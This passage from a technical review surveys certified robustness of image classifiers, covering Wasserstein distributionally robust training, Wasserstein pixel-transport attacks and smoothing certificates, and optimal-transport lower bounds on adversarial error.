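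The maximum margin regulariser (MMR) of Croce and colleagues gives a robustness certificate. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each region of the input space where the same units are active. For each training image, MMR increases the distance to the edges of its region and to the decision boundary of the linear function that applies there. The smaller of the two distances is a valid certificate, because within it the network stays linear and its prediction can't change. This distance may be far smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, since crossing into another region needn't change the prediction. A verifier can then try to prove a larger radius.

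In max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, Ding and colleagues use an attack to look for the nearest adversarial example to each correctly classified image, then train the network at that point to push the boundary outwards. The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, so MMA gives no certificate either.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) combines a network with a classifier that has its own certificate. The network maps each image to a point in another space, called its embedding, and the classifier chooses the class of the nearest prototype, a learned typical example. Moving the embedding by δ changes its distance to any prototype by at most δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if the embedding moves by less than half the difference between its distance to the nearest prototype of another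 class and its distance to the nearest prototype.

This radius applies in the embedding space. Khan and colleagues prove that if the network stretches distances around the picture by a factor of at most L, a radius of ε in the embedding space guarantees a radius of ε/L in the input space. To keep L small, they add Gaussian noise to the training pictures and penalise the network whenever the embedding moves too far.

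They acknowledge that the resulting robustness is empirical, not certified, because random samples don't prove a bound on L. In high dimensions, random samples can miss a steep direction almost completely. Suppose a linear map on 3,072 inputs stretches one direction by 10 and preserves length in all the others. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, but random noise has so little of its length in the steep direction that the typical stretch is only about 1.016. A gradient-based attack would find that direction at once.

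Under PGD attacks with ε = 0.20 on MNIST, the combined model stayed about 52.9% accurate, while accuracy collapsed for all the models without the Lipschitz penalty.

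## Robustness to Wasserstein shifts of the data and of single images

The certificates discussed so far assume that the adversary can move each image anywhere within a Euclidean ball. Optimal transport offers other ways to define what the adversary may do. One is a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution, which contains other data distributions. Mass here represents a share of the images and moves through the space of possible images, and a guarantee over the ball limits the average loss. Another is a Wasserstein ball around a single image, which contains other images. In this case mass is brightness that moves from pixel to pixel, and the guarantee concerns the prediction for that one image.

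### The worst case over a ball of distributions

Let P₀ be the distribution of labelled images, ℓ(z) the loss on a labelled image z, and c(z, z₀) the cost of moving mass from z₀ to z. Write W_c(P, P₀) for the cost of the cheapest transport plan between P and P₀. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation looks for the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss

max of E_P[ℓ(z)] over all P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

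Changing a label usually has infinite cost, so the adversary can alter images but not labels.

Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but the dual problem needs only a search over one number, γ. The worst-case loss equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + E₀[φ_γ(z₀)], where φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of (ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀)),

and E₀ averages over P₀. One can think of γ as a price per unit of transport. The adversary moves each image to wherever the loss, minus the price of getting there, is largest.

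The upper bound in the theorem has a short proof. For every pair (z₀, z) in an optimal transport plan from P₀ to any P in the ball, the definition of φ_γ gives ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γ c(z, z₀). Averaging over the plan shows that E_P[ℓ] is at most E₀[φ_γ] + γρ. Every γ therefore gives an upper bound, and by the theorem the best γ makes the bound exact. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves this for continuous losses and convex, continuous costs.

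### Hinge loss as a robust problem

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the dual has a simple solution. Let the score be w·x, the label y be +1 or −1, and the loss be (1 − y w·x)₊. Let the transport cost be the Euclidean distance, so the set of shifted distributions is a Wasserstein-1 ball.

Moving an image by a distance t raises its loss by at most t‖w‖. If γ is at least ‖w‖, moving is never worth the price, and φ_γ is the ordinary hinge loss. If γ is below ‖w‖, the adversary gains more and more by moving the image further, and φ_γ is infinite. The best γ is therefore ‖w‖, and the worst-case loss is

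average hinge loss + ρ‖w‖.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove this for any norm on the inputs. The penalty is then ρ times the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·x over inputs x of norm one. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the adversary's change to an image is instead measured by the largest change in any pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The formula assumes that inputs can take any value, but it is still an upper bound when colour values are limited to between 0 and 1.

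The norm ‖w‖ is also the Lipschitz constant of the score, so guarding a linear classifier against shifts of the data is the same as penalising that constant. A standard support vector machine penalises ‖w‖² instead, but for each ρ some weight on ‖w‖² gives the same solution.

For a nonlinear score f with Lipschitz constant L, the same choice of γ shows that the worst-case hinge loss is at most the average hinge loss plus ρL. A shift of size ρ therefore raises the average hinge loss of a 1-Lipschitz network by at most ρ. The argument extends to the hinge-KR loss, which changes by at most 2 + λ per unit of score when the classes are equally common, so the shift raises this loss by at most (2 + λ)ρ for such a network.

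Other results extend the link between robustness and slope. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) covers Wasserstein distances of order p, which average the p-th power of the distance. If the loss is the p-th power of the hinge, the p-th root of the worst-case loss equals the p-th root of the average loss plus ρ times the dual norm. Gao and Chen (2017) show in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that for a broad class of losses, including non-convex ones, the robust problem is asymptotically equivalent to adding a penalty on the length of the gradient. They apply this result to training Wasserstein GANs.

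### Why a bound on the average is not a certificate

A Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that mass moves, so the adversary can move a few images far and leave the rest alone. With 10,000 images and a radius of ρ = 0.01, the distances can add up to 100, which allows the adversary to move every image by 0.01 or just 100 images by 1 each. A low worst-case average therefore doesn't show that any particular image is safe.

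The adversary can even split an image's mass and move only part of it. Suppose the data are a single positive image with a score of 3, ‖w‖ = 1 and ρ = 1. Moving the whole image by 1 lowers its score to 2, where the hinge loss is still zero. Moving a tenth of its mass by 10 lowers that part's score to −7 and raises its loss to 8, so the average loss is 0.8. Moving a hundredth of the mass by 100 gives an average of 0.98. The average approaches ρ‖w‖ = 1 as the adversary moves smaller shares further. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct such sequences for linear classifiers in general. They also prove that splitting gives the adversary no advantage if, for every w, at least one training image lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this condition means that no linear classifier separates the training data with the full margin.

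Adversarial training gives each image its own budget. It minimises

E₀[max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + u)],

where the label stays fixed. This is also a distributionally robust problem, with a transport cost of zero up to a distance of ε and infinity beyond it. Any distribution with a finite transport cost then moves every image by at most ε, and the adversary can't save budget on one image to spend it on another.

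The two kinds of budget are related because, if the cost is the squared distance and ρ = ε², the Wasserstein ball contains every distribution obtained by moving each image by at most ε. An upper bound on the worst-case loss over the ball therefore also bounds the average loss under the strongest attack of size ε. With cross-entropy, a misclassified image has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, because its true class has a probability of at most one half. If the bound is 0.07, attacks of size ε can make the classifier wrong on at most about 10% of the images. This guarantees a minimum robust accuracy for the data set but doesn't identify the robust images.

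### The training algorithm of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi

Solving the robust problem for a fixed ρ is generally intractable for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues fix the price γ instead and minimise the average of φ_γ. Their cost is the squared Euclidean distance between images. Each training step does the following:

1. It draws a training image z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, it takes 15 gradient steps to increase ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖².
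3. It updates the network's weights with the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered image.

At the exact maximum, the gradient in step 3 is also the gradient of φ_γ, so training doesn't need to differentiate through the search. The method resembles adversarial training, but it limits the change to each image with a penalty instead of a fixed radius, so images move different distances. The average squared distance they move is the radius ρ̂ that training has achieved.

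Step 2 finds the true maximum only if the objective has a single peak. Along one direction, suppose the loss rises by gt + Lt²/2 over a distance t, where g is its slope at the image and L is the rate at which the slope changes. Subtracting the penalty γt² leaves a curve that peaks at t = g/(2γ − L), provided that 2γ exceeds L. With g = 1 and L = 2, setting γ = 2 moves the image by 0.5, and setting γ = 1.1 moves it by 5. At γ = 1 there is no peak. Lowering γ therefore trains for more robustness but brings the search closer to the point where it fails. The theory of Sinha and colleagues, which also covers other transport costs, requires γ ≥ L.

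This requires a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz. ReLU networks don't have one because their slope jumps at every kink. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst change for ReLU networks is NP-hard, and instead use the exponential linear unit (ELU), a smooth activation. Hinge-KR networks, however, need activations with kinks, such as MaxMin.

The search is unnecessary if the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. In that case, φ_γ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most the maximum of Kt − γt² over distances t, which is K²/(4γ). Choosing the best γ then bounds the worst-case loss by the average loss plus K√ρ. For a 1-Lipschitz network, K follows from the loss function, so one can compute this bound without attacking any image.

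### What the certificate covers

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the ball around the true data distribution. With high probability, this loss is at most

γρ + the average of φ_γ over the training set + a statistical error term.

The bound holds for all γ and ρ at once, and for all networks in the class considered. Apart from the error term, it is exact at the achieved radius ρ̂. The error term shrinks with the square root of the number of training images but grows with the network's complexity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use.

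They also give a version for a fixed test set. The average of φ_γ over the test images is used without the error term to bound the worst-case loss for distributions near that test set, but the bound does not cover new images. It also requires the true value of φ_γ. Gradient ascent that stops early or reaches a local maximum below the global one returns a value that is too low, so the certificate can fail in the same way as one that relies on unfinished power iteration.

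On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used their method to train a convolutional ELU network with γ of about 0.37. They compared it with an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, whose training attacks had radius √ρ̂. All five had a test accuracy of at least 99%. The adversarially trained networks all withstood projected gradient attacks better than the ordinary network. The new method did best against small attacks but worse than the others against large ones. Training with it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to other adversarial training.

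The guarantee did not cover all of the MNIST data, because at this γ the objective in step 2 was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, it was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images, and they describe the method at such settings as a heuristic like the others. Checking the curvature at a training image is only an approximate test, because the search moves away from that image. Their plots show the certificate above the measured worst-case loss and close to it near ρ̂, but they omit the statistical error term. The plots are therefore evidence that the dual bound is tight, but they do not show that the full certificate is small.

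### Moving brightness between pixels

A Wasserstein ball around a single image is meant to capture changes such as small shifts and rotations, which hardly alter what a person sees but can be very large in Euclidean distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) scales the image's total brightness to one and measures a change by the amount of brightness moved times the distance it moves in pixels. With a radius of 0.1, an adversary can move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

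Suppose a black image of 28 × 28 pixels has a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Shifting the stroke by one pixel moves all the brightness by one pixel, so the transport cost is 1. Because 20 pixels change from white to black and 20 from black to white, the Euclidean distance is √40 ≈ 6.3, about 45 times the common radius of 36/255. Shifting the stroke by ten pixels multiplies the transport cost by ten, but the Euclidean distance is still 6.3. If the stroke instead stays in place and 10% of its brightness moves to a column 14 pixels away, a faint copy appears there. The Euclidean distance is then only 0.63, but the transport cost is 1.4, more than for the one-pixel shift.

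Real digits behave similarly. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) measured both distances over the MNIST test set. Shifting the images by 5% of their width gave an average transport cost of 1.0 and a Euclidean distance of 5.2. A 20% shift gave 4.2 and 10.3.

The attack by Wong and colleagues alternates gradient steps with a projection back onto the Wasserstein ball. Exact projection requires solving a quadratic programme over a transport plan with one entry for every pair of pixels. To speed this up, they add an entropy term, which spreads out the plan and allows a fast iterative solution with a variant of the Sinkhorn algorithm. They also let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood.

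At radius 0.1, the attack reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the same attack raised accuracy under attack to 76% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 80.7%. The accuracy of a network with certified training against small changes to every pixel fell only from 66% to 61%, although its training had not included this attack.

### Stronger attacks

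Hu, Salman and colleagues found two flaws in this set-up. The distance is computed after scaling each image's total brightness to one, so a uniformly dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images. They therefore require the total brightness to stay the same. The original attack also cuts off pixel values above 1 after the projection, which can push the image out of the ball. With a stronger attack, the resulting images exceeded the allowed distance by 50% on average.

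Hu, Salman and colleagues project onto valid images inside the ball and take larger steps that follow the gradient instead of only its signs. On MNIST at a radius of about 0.13, the network that Wong and colleagues had defended was 94% accurate under the old attack and 39% under the new one. Adversarial training with the new attack raised accuracy under that attack from 39% to 81%.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced much of the old attack's weakness to its approximate projection. They took two random vectors at a transport distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would lie at a distance of 0.5. The old method returned points at distances between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the strength of the entropy term, so the attack left part of its perturbation budget unused.

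Their own projection is exact up to numerical precision. The dual of the quadratic programme has one unknown, a penalty on transport much like γ above, which they find by bisection. A second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which replaces the projection with a simpler linear problem. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under each attack. For the old attack, it shows accuracy under the strongest setting that ran without numerical problems.

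| Data set | Radius | Old attack | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 61.2% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images. The comparison slightly favours the old attack, because Wu and colleagues forced only their own attacks to produce valid pixel values.

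Defended networks are also less accurate under the new attacks. At radius 0.005 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against the old attack was 41.2% accurate under the strongest of the three attacks, and a network trained with Frank-Wolfe was 56.8% accurate. The 76% accuracy that Wong and colleagues reported at radius 0.1, which is twenty times larger, was therefore mostly due to a weak attack.

Training against these attacks did little to improve accuracy on the shifts and rotations that motivated using the Wasserstein distance. When Hu, Salman and colleagues shifted MNIST images by 10% of their width, their defended network was 82.3% accurate and an ordinary one 85.8%. On CIFAR-10 images rotated by 10 degrees, the figures were 81.3% and 86.6%. The defence did raise accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images, from 35.1% to 69.5% at the mildest setting. The researchers suggest that the defended networks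 are robust only within a radius too small to cover most natural changes.

### Certificates for moved brightness

Bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values through the network, fails here even at small radii. In the stroke image, each white pixel holds 5% of the brightness, so moving all of one pixel's brightness to its neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of 0.05. At that radius, every pixel in the stroke can range from 0 to 1. A method that keeps only these ranges must allow for all the pixels being black at once, although no image in the ball is entirely black. Wong and colleagues concluded that provable defences would need new techniques.

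A Euclidean certificate also guarantees robustness to transport, but only within a small radius. Any brightness that moves travels at least one pixel, so a transport cost of ρ moves at most a share ρ of the total brightness M. The Euclidean change is largest, at √2ρM, when all of this brightness moves from one pixel to one other. A certified Euclidean radius r therefore guarantees a transport radius of r/(√2M). For the stroke, M is 20, so a Euclidean certificate of 0.5 gives a transport radius of about 0.018, far below the transport cost of a one-pixel shift.

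Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, developed the first certificate designed for the Wasserstein distance between images. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The noise moves brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of changing each pixel separately.

A single row of pixels shows why this helps. The flow of brightness across each border between neighbouring pixels determines how one row turns into another, and the Wasserstein distance between the rows is the sum of the absolute flows. Adding noise to the flows therefore turns a Wasserstein ball into a ball for the sum of absolute changes, for which certificates already existed. In two dimensions, many patterns of flow produce the same image, but the smallest total flow still equals the Wasserstein distance if distance is measured along rows and columns.

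The noise on each flow follows a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting the flows by a total of ρ changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(√2ρ/σ). The leading class's share of the votes can fall by this factor while a rival's share rises by it, so the prediction is safe if the leader's share is at least exp(2√2ρ/σ) times any rival's. Converting to straight-line distance between pixels costs another factor of √2. If the leader's share is p and all the other classes together have 1 − p, the certified radius is

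(σ/4) log(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.011. Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 noisy copies, with 95% confidence. Even if every copy received the same label, the radius at this noise level could not exceed about 0.020. More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

On MNIST, flow noise gave a best median certified radius of 0.0132, with 98.0% accuracy. Applying Laplace noise to each pixel separately and converting the certificate gave 0.0062 at best. Flow noise preserves more of the image because exchanging brightness within a region leaves the region's total unchanged. For a square of k × k pixels, per-pixel noise adds variance k²σ² to the total brightness, while flow noise changes the total only through exchanges across the border and adds at most 4kσ².

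On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, with an accuracy of 77.6%. At that radius, the adversary can move about 0.02% of the image's brightness by one pixel. Even the MNIST radius is about 75 times too small to cover a one-pixel shift of the stroke.

The median radius at which an attack fooled the smoothed MNIST network was about a hundred times the median certificate. Levine and Feizi used the attack of Wong and colleagues, so stronger attacks would probably narrow this gap. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied Wasserstein smoothing to time series, where each change corresponds to exactly one pattern of flow, as in a row of pixels. Even there, smoothing improved accuracy only somewhat under small attacks and gave no reasonable defence at a transport distance of about 0.06.

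### Transport between features

Some defences apply optimal transport to a network's features, the outputs of an inner layer, rather than using it to define the attack. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adds a loss term to adversarial training that pulls together the feature distributions of clean images and their attacked copies. The term is based on Sinkhorn's approximation to the transport distance. The paper evaluates the defence by its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it does not provide a certified radius.

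Matching the feature distributions of clean and attacked images does not ensure correct classification. Suppose a clean image of a cat has a feature value of 1 and a clean image of a dog has −1, and an attack swaps the two values. Both distributions have half their mass at 1 and half at −1, so the transport distance is zero, but the classifier gets both attacked images wrong. The method therefore also depends on the ordinary classification loss, which uses the labels.

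*OTAD* (2024) instead uses optimal transport to obtain a feature map with a limited slope. For the squared distance, Brenier's theorem states that under mild conditions the optimal transport map is the gradient of a convex function. If the curvature of that function is at most L, the map is L-Lipschitz. OTAD first trains a residual network so that the pairing of training images with their features is close to an optimal transport plan. For a new image, it then solves a convex problem to find features consistent with a map of this kind that also fits nearby training images and their features. The resulting map has a local Lipschitz bound. Certifying a prediction would also require knowing how far around the image the bound holds and how large the classifier's margin is there.

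The experiments tested OTAD against attacks on images, single-cell gene-activity data and industrial tables, and compared it with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which also rely on stored examples. They included versions without residual connections, because the link to optimal transport comes from the theory of residual networks. The variant OTAD-T handles more complex data sets, and OTAD-T-NN replaces the convex problem with a trained neural network to save time. The approximation in OTAD-T-NN may not satisfy the exact solution's Lipschitz bound, so the evidence for its robustness comes from tests with gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) continues in this direction by applying the geometry of optimal transport to robust learning.

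## The lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach

Optimal transport also gives a limit on what any defence can achieve. The adversarial error of a classifier at radius ε is the share of pictures it gets wrong when an ideal attacker may move each one by up to ε. It equals one minus the true robust accuracy. If pictures of different classes lie close together, no classifier can make this error small, whatever its architecture or loss. A lower bound on the error therefore gives an upper bound on certified robust accuracy (CRA).

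### The formula for two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, give an exact formula for two equally likely classes. Their transport cost is 1 for each unit of mass that travels further than 2ε, and zero for shorter trips. If D is the cost of the cheapest plan between the classes, then

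least adversarial error = ½(1 − D).

If two pictures from opposite classes are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, so an attacker can turn either picture into the midpoint. The classifier has to give the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for one of the two originals. A transport plan pairs pictures from one class with pictures from the other, and its cost is the share of pairs more than 2ε apart. Under attack, any classifier fails on at least one picture in each of the remaining pairs. Its error rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least 1 minus the cost, and their average is at least half of that. The plan with the lowest cost gives the largest lower bound.

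Some classifier reaches the bound. Strassen's theorem, which is the dual problem for this cost, states that D is the largest value of

P₊(A) − P₋(A′)

over closed sets A, where A′ contains every point within 2ε of A. Take the best A and predict the positive class within ε of it. An attacker can't move a positive picture in A out of this region, and can move a negative picture into it only from within 2ε of A. The error is therefore at most ½[1 − P₊(A) + P₋(A′)], which equals ½(1 − D).

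At ε = 0, the formula gives the Bayes error, the error of the best classifier without an attack. Pydi and Jog prove that the lowest adversarial error is ½, no better than guessing, exactly when some plan moves all the mass by at most 2ε.

The Wasserstein-1 distance W gives a weaker bound. The new cost never exceeds the distance travelled divided by 2ε, so D is at most W/(2ε) and the lowest adversarial error is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). Classes with a small Wasserstein distance between them are hard to classify robustly, but a large distance does not guarantee that a low adversarial error is achievable.

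### The four-point example

In the four-point example, the two classes alternate at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each class has masses of 0.6 and 0.4 at its two points. For ε below 0.5, any two points from opposite classes are more than 2ε apart. The transport cost is therefore 1 for every unit of mass, so D = 1 and the lowest adversarial error is 0.

If the ball includes its boundary, neighbouring points conflict at ε = 0.5. The point at 3 has a positive mass of 0.6, but its only neighbour, at 2, can take at most 0.4. The remaining 0.2 has to go to the point at 0, so D = 0.2 and the lowest error is 0.4.

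Listing the conflicts confirms this. The conflicting pairs are 0 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 3, so a classifier can be robustly right on 0 and 2, on 1 and 3, or on 0 and 3. The first two choices each cover half of the total mass and the third covers 60%, so the least error is 0.4. It stays there until ε reaches 1.5, where 0 and 3 also conflict and the least error rises to ½. At ε = 1, the weaker bound from W = 1.4 is only 0.15.

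The best classifier depends on the radius. The zigzag is optimal below 0.5, and the KR classifier, with its 40% ordinary error, is optimal from 0.5 up to 1.5. This trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, so better training can't remove it. Bhagoji and colleagues find the same effect for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, but if the noise is equally large in all directions and the attack is Euclidean, one linear classifier is optimal at every radius. If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, any feature whose class means are within ε of zero becomes useless, although it helps when there is no attack.

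### More than two classes

With several classes, an attacker can move images from three or more of them to the same point. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, express this as a transport problem with one distribution per class. The attacker moves each class's mass by at most ε. The classifier's best choice at each point is the class with the most mass there. The attacker therefore minimises the sum of these largest masses over all points, and the lowest error any classifier can reach is one minus the minimum sum.

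*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes the same quantity for a finite set of pictures with a linear programme. The classifier may choose its answer at random, and q is the probability that it is right about a given picture under attack. If the balls around several pictures from different classes share a point, their values of q add up to at most 1. The highest average q under these constraints is the best possible robust accuracy.

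Suppose three equally likely pictures, one from each of three classes, form a triangle with sides of length 1. Each pair of balls overlaps once ε reaches 0.5, but all three share a point only once ε reaches 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Between these radii, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes has an error of ½, while a deterministic one can be right about only one picture, so its lowest error is ⅔. Above 0.577, the lowest error is ⅔ for both. (Dai and colleagues give formulas for the accuracy on such triples but label it as the loss.) With only two classes, choosing at random never lowers the minimum error.

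Because the number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes, *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) ignores groups above a chosen size. This only weakens the attacker, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the triangle example, when the perturbation size is above 0.577, counting only pairs gives ½ instead of ⅔, the largest gap possible under their theorem.

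On real images the gap is much smaller. At radius 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million quadruples in CIFAR-10, but including them didn't change the bound. At radius 4, computing the bound took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with triples. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the multi-class theory to loss functions other than the error count.

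### Bounds on image data

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the two-class bound for classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, using 2,000 training pictures per class. They checked whether each pair of pictures from opposite classes was closer or further apart than 2ε, then found the matching with the fewest pairs further apart than 2ε. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) repeats the test with 5,000 pictures per class and finds that the minimum cross-entropy is zero up to a Euclidean radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The minimum error is zero up to the same radii, because both become positive as soon as one pair from opposite classes is closer than 2ε. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 5.0, the minimum cross-entropy is about 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

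If the attacker can change every colour value by up to ε, the bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is almost always zero until ε = 0.5. At that point, the attacker can turn any picture uniform grey, so the lowest possible error jumps to ½. For CIFAR-10, the bound becomes positive only above ε = 0.2.

These radii are much larger than those in most benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, 4.0 is 28 times the usual 36/255 and 9 times 108/255. The radii are this large because two pictures conflict only when ε is at least half the distance between them. In Dai and colleagues' figures, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 picture to the nearest picture of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class.

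Published defences do much worse than the bound. The best certified models that Dai and colleagues found had errors of 27% and 44% on MNIST at radii 1.52 and 2.0, and 60% and 80% on CIFAR-10 at radii 1.0 and 2.0. The paper gives the lowest possible error as 0 in all four cases. The figure for MNIST at radius 2.0 should be slightly higher, because the paper's own calculation for the digits 1, 4 and 7 gives 0.45%. That implies at least 0.1% for all ten digits, which is still far below 44%.

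### From the sample to the population

All these bounds treat a finite set of pictures as if it were the whole distribution, so on average they underestimate the lowest possible error on new pictures. This is because the best classifier for the population has, on average, the same error on a random sample as on the population, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. In Dai and colleagues' results for the digits 1, 4 and 7, the bound rises with the number of pictures.

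| Radius | All training pictures | 1,000 training pictures per class | 1,000 test pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |

In high dimensions, the bound computed from samples can be far below the true minimum error. Suppose two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 2 apart. Without an attack, the best classifier has an error of 16%. At ε = 1, an attacker can make the two distributions coincide, so no classifier can do better than guessing. But two random samples are about 78 apart, so with 5,000 samples per class the computed bound would stay at zero until ε was around 36. Experiments with Gaussian data in the 2021 paper on cross-entropy show this gap and that it grows with the dimension.

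Pydi and Jog tried to account for unseen pictures by adding Gaussian noise to the training set. For CIFAR-10 cats and dogs at radius 3, this raised the lower bound on adversarial error from 0 to 25%. They set the noise level σ to half the mean distance between pictures of the two classes. If σ is the standard deviation of each colour value, it is more than 4, although the values only run from 0 to 1. The 25% is therefore a limit for extremely noisy pictures, and we can infer little from it about ordinary ones.

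Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how fast the sample problem approaches the population problem. With a fixed radius, the least error can jump when the data change slightly. In their example, three equally likely points from different classes have a least error of ⅔, but moving one outwards by any amount reduces it to ⅓. They therefore replace the fixed radius with a smoother cost, such as the distance raised to a power above one. The excess risk of the best sample classifier on the population then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) for n pictures in d ≥ 3 dimensions. At that rate, halving the bound on excess risk takes 2^d times as many pictures. For bounded data, a smaller effective dimension can replace d, but even 20 dimensions would require about a million times as many pictures.

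More data can't remove all of the error, however. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a lower bound on every classifier's error by considering an interval in which the more likely class changes. A classifier that gives the whole interval one label is wrong on part of it, while one that uses both labels has a boundary there, and an attacker can move nearby points across it. Above a certain attack radius, which depends on the number of examples, this error is larger than the error from having too little data.

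### Where the gap comes from

The lower bound on adversarial error is zero at benchmark radii, so conflicts between training pictures can't explain the errors of certified networks. For two classes, the 1-Lipschitz constraint can't explain them either, since it still allows certificates of ε when pictures from opposite classes are at least 2ε apart.

At small radii, the main problem is probably generalisation. The network that Béthune and colleagues trained on random labels was robust on most of its training images at a radius of 36/255 but learned nothing about new ones.

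At larger radii, training itself fails. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on three CIFAR-10 classes. Its error on the training images was about 60% at a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Larger networks helped only at radius 1, the smallest radius tested. Removing the images that even the best classifier would get wrong raised the error, from 57% to 64% at radius 3.

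The loss function could also cause the gap, because training minimises a smooth or convex substitute for the number of errors. If two pictures from opposite classes conflict, a score of zero everywhere minimises the hinge loss under attack. A score that oscillates very slightly around zero has almost the same loss, but an attacker can make it misclassify both pictures, whereas a constant prediction would get one right. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) shows that, for a class of losses, minimising the substitute guarantees minimising the adversarial error exactly when the best classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the error. Training sets without conflicts meet this condition, so this problem does not explain the gap at benchmark radii.

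### Limits from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, they argue that the classes themselves overlap and that requiring robustness increases the overlap. They calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%. Certified training had raised it from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so less than five percentage points would be left to gain.

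The unavoidable error of 32.5% differs from the transport bound of zero because the two calculations assume different distributions. In a finite sample where each picture appears once with one label, the Bayes error is zero by construction. Zhang and Sun are right to account for uncertainty in the data distribution, but their limit is only as reliable as their estimate of the overlap between classes.

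Ambiguous pictures alone can't account for the 32.5%, since ordinary networks classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Most of it must come from pictures that are clear but close to another class, and this part is the hardest to estimate from a sample in thousands of dimensions. The limit's agreement with published results is weak evidence for it, because any limit above the current record would also agree with them. The BRONet of Lai and colleagues has since reached 69.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, but this would refute the limit only if both figures were for the same norm and radius.

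A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), allows the prediction to change in a small share of the ball. It proves that the unavoidable error is then at least the Bayes error for strict robustness within a much smaller radius. In 3,072 dimensions, 99% of an image's ball lies on the correct side of a flat boundary only about 0.04ε away, which suggests how much smaller that radius is. A limit on certified accuracy can therefore be far stricter than a limit on accuracy under random noise of the same size.

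## Comparison with randomised smoothing, bound propagation and adversarial training

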